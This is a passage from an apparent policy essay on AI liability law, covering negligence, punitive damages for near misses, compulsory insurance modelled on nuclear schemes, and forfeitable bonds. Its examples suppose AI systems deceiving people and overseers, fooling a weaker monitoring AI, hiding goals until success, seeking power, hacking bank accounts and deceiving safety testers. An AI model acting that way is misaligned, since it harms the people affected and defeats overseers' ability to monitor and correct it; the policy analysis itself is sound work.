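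Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt another rule that would make negligence easier to prove. If a model does something that would be a crime or serious wrong if a person did it, he thinks the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the account holders could reach a jury without identifying a mistake in the model's training.

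Product liability is a third possibility. A toaster that leaves the factory with a loose wire has a manufacturing defect, and its maker is liable even if it inspected its products carefully. But Weil expects most AI faults to count as design defects, for which the victim must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. That is close to proving negligence. Product liability also requires a commercial sale, so it wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

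### Harm larger than the company

A defendant can't pay more than it owns, so liability can't make it account for harm beyond that amount. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in 1986 and called them the judgment-proof problem. A $1 trillion company liable for a $10 trillion catastrophe stops testing at 39 weeks, as it did in the earlier example when it considered only its own ruin.

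If the catastrophe would destroy the company anyway, liability adds no deterrent, because the company already stands to lose everything.

Negligence can work better than strict liability when the defendant could pay for much of the harm but not all of it. Suppose a company has $4 trillion and faces the same $10 trillion catastrophe. Under strict liability, it tests for 53 weeks. Under a perfectly enforced negligence rule, it tests for 62, because the last nine weeks cost about $180 million and let it avoid $200 million of expected liability. A company with $1 trillion would stop at 39 weeks under either rule, because avoiding the same $200 million would take 23 more weeks and cost $460 million.

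In practice the gap may be wider. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think it unfair or undesirable to impose an "enormous" or "indeterminate" burden. After a bad enough catastrophe, there might also be no courts left to impose liability. Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the possible harm is too large for any defendant or insurer to pay for.

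### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging companies for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. After a near miss, a court would make the company pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and fools a less capable AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total.

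The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each of the 100 participants therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. The defendants pay about 200 times as much as they would in compensation alone.

Weil defends this liability, which may look like punishment for something that never happened, on the grounds that the people who deployed the system probably couldn't have known its failure would be limited. The failure may have been limited because the system had narrow goals or a short time horizon, or because it had no opportunity to do worse. The deployers would owe less if they could show that they had good reason to be confident of the system's limits.

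An award of $2 billion gives the company the right incentive only if a near miss is almost certain. In general, if the probability of a near miss is q, the award must be

p·L / q

so that the company expects to pay p·L. If such a system has a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, the award has to be $20 billion. At 1 per cent it has to be $200 billion, which few companies could pay, and at 0.2 per cent it is the full $1 trillion. Weil recognises that near misses have to be likely. He says that there needn't be many of them, but that any given system should have a high probability of causing one before it causes a catastrophe.

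OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much larger the risk could be than the compensation. The attack did minimal damage, but if a jury had put the chance of a $300 billion disaster at 1 per cent, punitive damages under Weil's rule would have been $3 billion.

### Judges, juries and missing warnings

American law currently rules out most such awards. Courts allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and an AI company that made an honest mistake would usually have shown neither. Constitutional due process also limits the amount. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and Weil's example calls for 200 times. In 2007 it added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil wants to charge for a risk to outsiders, not for harm they have suffered, but a judge might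 see little difference.

Weil replies that punitive damages are needed whenever compensation alone would deter too little, whether or not the defendant acted maliciously. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument in 1998, but courts haven't adopted it, and Weil doesn't expect them to adopt his version either. He has more hope for legislation, because due process requires fair warning and a statute would warn companies in advance. A statute might meet that requirement, but a state legislature can't override a constitutional limit on the size of the award.

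Juries would also have to estimate tiny probabilities. If the jury in the clinical trial case had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, the punitive damages would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil points out that jurors would hear experts from both sides and, unlike a regulator deciding before the system's release, would know how it had failed. Juries also don't have to be accurate in every case, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average, and errors in both directions should roughly cancel out.

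Juries' errors cancel out only if companies can pay the largest awards. If the right award is $100 billion, but juries are equally likely to choose $10 billion or $190 billion, the average award is correct. But a company with $100 billion would pay only $55 billion on average, because it could not pay the larger award in full. Erratic juries would therefore weaken the deterrent most where the risks were greatest.

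Robin Hanson earlier proposed a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Punitive damages would rise with how many dangerous features from a set list the AI system had shown. Weil objects that many of the features vary by degree and that counting them equally is arbitrary. He would welcome a better formula, and says legislators could write one into law, but he doesn't think anyone has the technical knowledge to devise it yet.

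The hardest case for Weil is a catastrophe that comes without near misses. A system that hid its aims until it was sure of success would give nobody a reason to sue beforehand. Weil expects some dangerous systems to reveal themselves earlier, through failed attempts to gain power or because they care only about an immediate goal. He accepts that developers would take too many risks if they could be confident of avoiding such warnings. The incidents of 2026 support his expectation for current systems, which have failed visibly and often, but they are weaker evidence about more capable systems that understand what happens to AIs that misbehave.

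Companies might also learn to avoid only the small harms. After the clinical trial, a developer could have people check every consent form but leave the system just as likely to deceive people elsewhere. Weil would therefore impose the heaviest punitive damages when the most cost-effective way to prevent the small harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If checking forms were the most cost-effective remedy, the award would be small. This avoids rewarding superficial repairs, but it also means the company would pay little for the catastrophic risk.

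### Whether tort law should lead

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill gaps in AI regulation. If they had to choose, they would probably prefer regulation, but they see several advantages in lawsuits. Courts can judge each case after the facts are known and adapt more easily to new technology than a regulator that has to keep rewriting its rules. An industry may also find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency.

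They doubt that lawsuits can be the main solution, partly because a developer may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes (the judgment-proof problem). Victims may also be unable to prove what caused the harm, and some harms, such as election interference, involve no clear injury or property damage. Cases can take years or even decades, and because the parties usually settle before a ruling, judges get few chances to establish how the law applies to AI.

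Weil wants liability to be central to AI policy. He argues that regulators know less about frontier AI than the companies do and would have to write their rules before seeing how systems fail. Regulators can require proven precautions, but no known set of precautions would make an arbitrarily capable system safe. Courts are slow, but he argues that if a legislature announced strict liability and punitive damages in advance, companies would change their behaviour before anyone sued. He was still defending this plan in February 2026, in a talk described on the Berkman Klein Center's page *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

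Both sides want legislation to improve tort law, and both think liability can deter harms that companies can pay for. Weil also accepts that some direct regulation may be needed, for instance to protect frontier models from foreign spies. They disagree mainly about catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger case under existing American law, because Weil's solution needs a reform that he thinks courts are unlikely to make.

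Ramakrishnan has since added a more serious criticism. Most of what society knows about the dangers of frontier AI comes from the developers, and liability gives them a reason not to investigate those dangers. If a company studies its model and finds a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe, anyone who later sues it can use that finding as strong evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore calls liability "actively perverse" in certain respects. He wants governments or neutral experts to have the power to investigate AI models.

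Strict liability solves part of this problem, because a company owes compensation whether or not it knew of the danger. Punitive damages for near misses could recreate it, since their size depends on the evidence of risk. A court could assume the worst about a system its developer had failed to test, but it would first have to know which tests a careful developer would have run.

### Testing combined with liability

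A government could require the tests and then hold the company liable for what happens after release. In the January 2024 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that this combination comes close to the best possible outcome, even if companies can't pay for all the harm they do.

In their model, a developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm. More novel algorithms are more useful, but their effects are less certain. The developer sells the algorithm to N households for u, the full value that each user gets from it. Harm, written φ², falls equally on the developer and every household. Society should want the algorithm only if

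φ² ≤ u/(N + 1)

but an unregulated developer releases it whenever φ² ≤ u. With a million households, it tolerates about a million times too much harm.

Making the developer pay for all the harm removes this difference. Capping the payment at the developer's revenue would not change its decision about whether to release the algorithm, as long as it knows the harm in advance. If the harm would exceed its revenue, the developer won't release the algorithm, because it would lose all that revenue and still suffer its own share of the harm. If the harm would be smaller, the developer pays for all of it, just as it would without the cap.

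The limit on what a developer can pay matters a great deal when the harm is uncertain. Suppose a product would earn $10 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of doing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer can lose at most the $10 billion, so it expects to pay only $1 billion and releases the product. Now suppose the government first requires a trial on a small group that reveals whether the product is harmful. If it is, the developer expects to lose all its revenue and withdraws the product. If it isn't, the developer sells it without needing a regulator's permission.

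Mandatory trials waste time when a product is so predictable that immediate release would be better. Guerreiro and colleagues considered this a minor drawback, since a trial usually takes up little of a product's life. More importantly, they assumed that a trial fully reveals the harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues drop that assumption in the May 2026 version. They now find that limited liability fails even after a trial, and that the regulator must be able to refuse a release. Suppose a trial leaves a 1 per cent chance that the same product will do $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million, so it releases the product.

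The two results apply to different kinds of AI risk. Sycophancy like the kind OpenAI found in GPT-4o would probably show up in a trial that looked for it, so mandatory testing and liability could be enough. A system that behaves well until it has more influence might pass the same trial, so the 2026 result applies better to that kind of risk.

### When many releases contribute

To win a lawsuit, a victim normally has to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the earlier example, computer security collapsed after more than 400 AI releases had gradually weakened it, and cancelling any one release would have made almost no difference. Each developer could truthfully say that the collapse would have happened anyway.

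Weil sees the same difficulty in climate change, where a victim would need to sue practically the whole world. Even when only one AI system is responsible, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login.

Courts can deal with harm that has a few contributors. If one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it, Weil says a victim might be able to sue all three. In many American states, the victim can collect the full amount from any one company found liable, which can then seek contributions from the others. Kretschmer and colleagues want the law to divide liability between developers and deployers according to where the danger comes from. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*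 (2026). The experts gave governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI the greatest responsibility for addressing its risks, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable.

Market-share liability goes further. In 1980 the California Supreme Court ruled on the case of women who had developed cancer because their mothers took DES, a drug prescribed during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES, and decades later the daughters couldn't tell which company's pills their mothers had taken. The court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share.

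If courts applied this rule to AI and the companies could pay, a company with a quarter of the market would pay a quarter of any harm, whoever caused it. Its private share of harm in the testing-time model would be 25 per cent, and it would test for 48 weeks. A company with 1 per cent of the market would test for 16 weeks, and one with a millionth of the market would not test at all. The rule would work fairly well for a few large developers, but very badly for the many small deployers in a Type-2b case.

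DES also differed from AI because every manufacturer sold essentially the same drug, so market share was a reasonable guide to the harm each had done. If liability for AI depended only on sales, a careful company would pay as much per customer as a careless one. A court could adjust for the danger of each system, but it would then need the same measure of risk that a tax requires.

Climate lawsuits show how difficult such claims are. Kivalina, an Alaskan village that was losing its land to erosion, sued ExxonMobil and other energy companies in 2008 for the cost of moving. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, partly because the village couldn't trace its losses to those companies. Honolulu has instead sued oil companies, accusing them of deceiving the public about the dangers of their products. The US Supreme Court declined to stop that lawsuit in January 2025. An AI company that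 misled people about its safety work might face a similar claim, even if nobody could say how much of the harm was its fault.

A German case came closer to dividing responsibility by contribution. In 2015 a Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, sued the energy company RWE because a melting glacier threatened to flood his home. He asked RWE to pay 0.47 per cent of the cost of flood protection, to match its estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. Ten years later the court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable, but it rejected his claim because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1 per cent. Nobody could calculate an AI company's share of a loss of public trust in the same way.

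### Pressure on rivals and foreign courts

Weil concedes that liability can't make companies pay for the pressure they put on rivals. Suppose Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI rushes out its next system in response, and that system injures someone. He thinks the victim could sue OpenAI but couldn't plausibly hold Meta responsible.

In the testing-time model, a company with close rivals and no liability released its AI model immediately. If it had to pay for all the harm and could afford to, it would test for 46 weeks. Liability would therefore close most of the gap in testing time even in a race. Rivalry accounts for the remaining 16 weeks, which is why Weil also suggests antitrust exemptions and international coordination.

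Victims may also be unable to collect from a foreign developer that has few assets in the United States, even if an American court rules in their favor. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that it is politically feasible. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because a company that gives its model away may have no American assets for a court to seize, while one that sells to Americans usually has some.

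Governments are even harder to hold liable. The law shields many of them from lawsuits, and Weil notes that officials respond more to political pressure than to financial losses. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would be much less effective.

### The law in December 2026

According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Europe relies more on testing and prohibitions before release, while the United States relies more on lawsuits after harm. The American government has no general power to license frontier models. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the relevant section of Executive Order 14409 does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new AI models.

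The European Union's new Product Liability Directive also strengthens liability. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes death, injury, property damage or loss of data, even if the manufacturer was not careless. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive also ends countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability.

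Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it wouldn't help a company whose computers an AI agent had attacked. It doesn't provide for punitive damages after near misses either. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove fault, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Even that proposal would have put off considering general strict liability for AI until a review five years after the new rules took effect.

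Most liability law in the United States is state law. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Victims must still prove the rest of their case.

Other proposals would trade some liability for better safety practices. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a plan by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, for government-licensed private bodies to set safety standards. Companies that met the standards would be immune from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, similarly offered certified developers a legal defence. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors. Independent audits would reduce the problem that Ramakrishnan describes, because developers would no longer be the only ones looking for danger.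 But immunity would be a bad trade if the standards were weak, because certified companies would have less reason to exceed them.

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI products. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the developers disclose how the models work and where they fail.

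The leading court cases concern chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed and treated the chatbot app as a product for some of the claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his death, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that in 2024 the company cut months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o to one week to launch before a competing Google product. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. If the case reaches a jury, the jurors may have to decide whether a week of testing was reasonable care.

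## Compulsory insurance, bonds and state backing

A jury can make a company pay only after somebody has suffered harm, and by then the company may not have enough money. Compulsory insurance requires a developer to buy cover before it releases a model, so the developer pays part of the cost of possible judgments in advance, through its premiums. If the company goes bankrupt, its victims can still collect from the insurer, up to the limit of the policy.

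In the testing-time model, an insurer that covered the whole $10 trillion catastrophe and charged the expected loss would have the same effect as the ideal tax. Nobody sells that much cover, but a smaller policy can still help if the company has few assets. If liability were its only reason to test, a start-up worth $10 billion would release its model at once. With compulsory cover of $200 billion, it would test for nearly 24 weeks. A company worth $1 trillion has much more than that to lose, so the same cover would lengthen its testing only from 39 weeks to 41.

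Compulsory insurance works only if the premium falls as testing reduces the risk. Suppose the worst possible harm is $200 billion, which the $1 trillion company could pay itself. Without insurance, it would test for 23 weeks. With full cover at a flat price, it would have no financial reason to test, because the insurer would bear the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting their customers, refusing to cover careless ones and making customers pay part of each loss.

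### Who judges the risk

Weil wants legislators to require liability insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer would be allowed to deploy a model only if an insurer would sell it an affordable policy or it could raise enough capital to cover the losses itself. He describes this as a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation. The regulator would have to measure what the model can do, which is easier than measuring its residual risk, and the insurer would judge how likely the model is to do harm. Weil expects the insurer to be more cautious than the developer.

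The most optimistic developer tends to release first. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, points out that a premium is a definite cost even to a developer that underestimates the risk. But such a developer will buy from the insurer that quotes the lowest price, which may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout notes that insurers often charge extra when they are uncertain, probably to avoid this mistake.

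The insurer also needs to lose money when it is wrong. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that governments license to check AI companies. Paying these regulators only for catching unsafe companies backfires. If a regulator becomes good at it, companies behave safely and the regulator earns nothing, so it has little reason to invest in better tests. It is better to pay regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. Insurance already works much like this, since the insurer keeps the premium unless something goes wrong. However, an insurer with a $50 million policy loses at most $50 million by misjudging a catastrophe.

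### How America insures nuclear power

The usual model for insuring a technology that could cause a catastrophe is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. Plant owners are liable for all nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law caps what they owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains who pays after an accident.

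| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 per cent on top of the second layer |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | No set amount |

The second layer is "retrospective premiums", which owners pay only after an accident at any plant has used up the first layer. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. The first layer is cheap, costing the average site about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

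Supporters of the Act say it gives victims a secure source of compensation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Critics call the cap a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

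Cover on this scale would not by itself lead a company to test an AI model for longer. The first week of testing would cost $20 million and reduce the premium on $16.3 billion of cover by less than $16 million.

### Did insurance make reactors safer?

No American nuclear accident has ever used up the first layer of insurance. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that insurance contributed to safety, because serious accidents are so rare and the government was also inspecting the plants.

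Trout has more direct evidence from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of coverage, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with owners. A second insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body. When two top executives at one utility ignored warnings, the institute shared those warnings with the utility's board and the government regulator, which led to the executives' dismissal.

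These are good examples of private bodies improving safety. But the industry founded the institute in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident and 22 years after insurance became compulsory. The accident and the fear of stricter regulation were probably stronger reasons for founding it than the premiums were.

In the second layer, every owner pays for an accident at any plant, so each has a reason to watch the others. This could suit AI well. Suppose five AI developers would each owe $40 billion if any of them caused a catastrophe. If one prepared to release an untested model with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, each of the others would face an expected cost of $400 million, enough to pay for many inspections. The pressure would fall on the least careful company, where it is most useful. It would be weaker if the catastrophe would ruin all five anyway.

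### Weil's objection to copying the Act

Trout wants to adapt the nuclear scheme to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, whether or not it was careless, and would have to carry insurance. He thinks a cap much above $200 billion would reduce the number of AI projects without making developers more careful.

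Weil objects that a cap on liability makes the public bear the worst outcomes. He finds this more defensible for nuclear power because, even if developers pay for only part of a disaster, regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody can yet do the same for advanced AI, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear that risk. In his view, the Price-Anderson model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

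Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, so a legal cap well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make it pay more than it does now. This is right for the $10 billion start-up, but a cap of $200 billion would be a large concession to a company worth $1 trillion. The testing-time model also gives Weil some support on how much more care companies would take under a higher cap. Each doubling of the amount at stake adds only about seven weeks of testing, but those seven weeks halve the remaining risk.

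### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments already cover some disaster losses beyond what private insurance pays. Under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, private insurance covers at least €700 million, the country concerned at least €500 million more, and the member states together at least another €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that a government likewise cover AI catastrophes too large for any private insurer.

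Every developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its methods, would have to join. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would take on their liability for an uninsurable disaster. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. Independent experts and the developers would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey, perhaps yearly.

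Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers. Respondents give their own estimate and predict how others will answer, and they earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted. If 30 per cent choose "1 in 500" when the average prediction was 15 per cent, that answer scores ln(30/15), about 0.69. If 7.5 per cent choose it, it scores −0.69. People who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so each respondent should expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted, provided that enough of the others are honest too.

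Developers would still want low fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, and making sure most respondents have no stake in the result. A developer could then gain by exaggerating the danger of its rivals' models. Trout counts this as an advantage because it makes secret agreements to understate the risk harder to sustain, but it could also push the estimates too high.

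If the survey put the risk at 0.2 per cent and the agency put the harm at $10 trillion, the fee would be $20 billion, the same as the ideal tax. Trout says the scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, though it adds a government promise to pay the victims. That promise would be valuable after a disaster that society survives, but it is no use against human extinction, where only the fee's effect on developers matters.

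The scheme shares the tax's main weakness. Trout complains that the fees nuclear plants once paid for government cover depended only on power output, so owners could not lower them by running a plant more safely. Yet he recommends basing his own fee on computing power and keeping the scale unchanged between surveys. A developer that tested a model for another 46 weeks might persuade experts to lower everybody's fees next time, but it would save nothing on that model unless the agency adjusted fees for each company's precautions. The truth serum also rewards experts for honesty rather than knowledge, and honest experts may all be wrong about a disaster that has never happened.

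Part of the revenue would pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with more contributors. Under the usual formula, a project that receives $4 million from one developer gets nothing from the government, while a project that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets another $12 million. This rewards research that helps the whole industry, which companies otherwise have too little reason to fund.

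Trout prefers his scheme to Weil's punitive damages for near misses. He shares the doubts described earlier about constitutional limits, a lack of warning signs and erratic juries. He adds that developers would learn very little from the threat of damages about which risks to reduce, so they might spend the money on lawyers instead. Developers would owe Trout's fee even if a system gave no warning before the catastrophe, which is a clear advantage. But his experts, unlike Weil's juries, would have to estimate a model's risk before anyone had trained it.

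### Bonds that developers forfeit

A bond also makes a developer put up money in advance, but the developer gets it back if it follows the rules. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in 2025, proposes bonds to slow the race to deploy AI. In its model, two identical rivals, such as the United States and China, are close to building an extremely powerful AI system. The first to deploy spends I and, if the system is aligned, which happens with probability π, wins a prize worth V. The loser gets a share S of the prize. If the system is misaligned, both rivals lose D.

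The leader therefore expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. Each will try to deploy first once leading is better than following, which happens when the prize reaches

V = I / [π(1 − 2S)]

The loss D has disappeared because both rivals suffer it, whoever deploys. But a developer that counted its own possible loss would break even only at

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / [π(1 − S)]

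The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In it, each rival deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A larger D widens this region. A planner who counted both rivals' losses would wait for a still larger prize before deploying.

To correct this, a regulator would require a bond, B, that only the leader can lose. The paper's deployment threshold then becomes [I + (1 − π)B] / [π(1 − 2S)], and B must equal 2D for the threshold to match the planner's choice. The table assumes that I is $100 billion, π is 90 per cent, D is $10 trillion and the loser gets nothing.

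| Situation | Prize needed before deployment |
|---|---|
| Race without a bond | $111 billion |
| Race with a $100 billion bond, forfeited if the system is misaligned | $122 billion |
| Race with a $100 billion bond, forfeited on any uncertified release | $222 billion |
| One developer, counting only its own loss | $1.2 trillion |
| Planner, counting both developers' losses | $2.3 trillion |

The paper's formula matches the second row because it multiplies the bond by the chance of misalignment. The paper's text matches the third row, where a developer forfeits the bond by releasing a system without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. Because forfeiture is then certain, matching the planner's choice in this example would take a bond of $2 trillion instead of $20 trillion. Neither amount is feasible, and the paper concedes the same about its own figure, but it argues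 that even a smaller bond would help.

Any forfeit has to happen before a catastrophe because afterwards there may be no court to order payment and nobody alive to receive it. An independent custodian would therefore hold the money from the start, and it would be forfeited if the certificate were missing. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that the system was dangerous or wait for it to cause harm.

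The bond therefore works only if the certification is reliable. A system that deceived its testers would be certified, and its developer would get the money back. A developer that expected to win control of the world economy might also think skipping the tests was worth losing $100 billion. The paper therefore also suggests a "windfall clause" that gives the loser part of the winner's gains. In the example, the loser would need about 48 per cent, which rival states seem very unlikely to accept.

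### What insurers will cover

These proposals call for more cover, but insurers have been narrowing their ordinary policies. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to claims from any use of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions in filings for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

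These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A business that loses its cover may become more careful. But if it is too small to pay for the harm it causes, it has little more to lose than before, and its victims are worse off. Ordinary American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but US law requires nuclear plant owners to buy separate cover.

New policies fill only a small part of the gap. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the testing-time model, $50 million is the cost of two and a half weeks of testing. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Bloomberg Law reports that some of the new policies cover only a named model used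 for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems the customer can't explain, which could rule out most advanced AI.

Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for even a non-catastrophic harm, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

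Some people in the industry want the American government to provide a backstop. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes policies to build a stronger market, so that insurance speeds up AI adoption instead of slowing it. That is a reasonable aim for everyday business uses. But society may need a premium that slows the release of a dangerous frontier model, and cheap government cover would remove that restraint.

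### Pricing a shared risk without a loss history

Insurance is cheapest when customers' losses are independent. An insurer that covers 1,000 businesses, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a $50 million claim this year, expects to pay $500 million, and the chance of paying more than $1 billion is well under 1 per cent. If the businesses all use the same AI model, and the 1 per cent is the chance of a fault that hits them all, the expected cost is still $500 million, but the insurer needs $50 billion in reserve. If investors want 10 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve costs $5 billion a year, ten times the expected claims.

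Different models can also make the same mistakes, so insurers may still face correlated losses even if they spread their business across several developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, such losses are among insurers' chief worries.

The lack of past losses is a separate difficulty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines how insurers coped with other unfamiliar catastrophes. By then Trout worked for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research. Cyber insurers coped fairly well with the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused about $3 billion in insured losses, and claims across the industry came to only 32 per cent of premiums that year. Life insurers coped with Covid-19 because they had planned for pandemics, while property and cyber insurers suffered large losses from a risk they hadn't considered.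 Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they recognise, even very uncertain ones, but fail badly with those they never thought of.

This is only modest comfort, because cyber insurers did well partly by excluding or limiting cover for catastrophes, which AI policy needs most. A misaligned system might also fail in a way no insurer had imagined. And insurers priced the total cyber risk much better than the risk of each customer. Trout accepts the doubts of legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff about whether insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Premiums would depend mainly on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industries it serves, so they could discourage releases without rewarding longer testing.

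An insurer that can't calculate the right price can still set conditions. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company that protects its accounts with passwords alone, and an AI insurer could require a minimum period of testing. But it would need to know which tests were useful, and most of the people who know work for the developers. Trout therefore wants a law that makes the few largest developers buy a large amount of catastrophe-only insurance, preferably from a single insurer that they own together. No developer could use an insurer that it alone owned. A joint insurer would have the necessary experts and no rival to undercut it, but its owners would still have reason to ignore any harm beyond the policy's limit.

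Trout acknowledges that insurance is a poor remedy for diffuse harms, because liability insurers pay only when the law holds a customer responsible. Premiums would therefore not rise for thousands of deployers who each weakened public trust a little.
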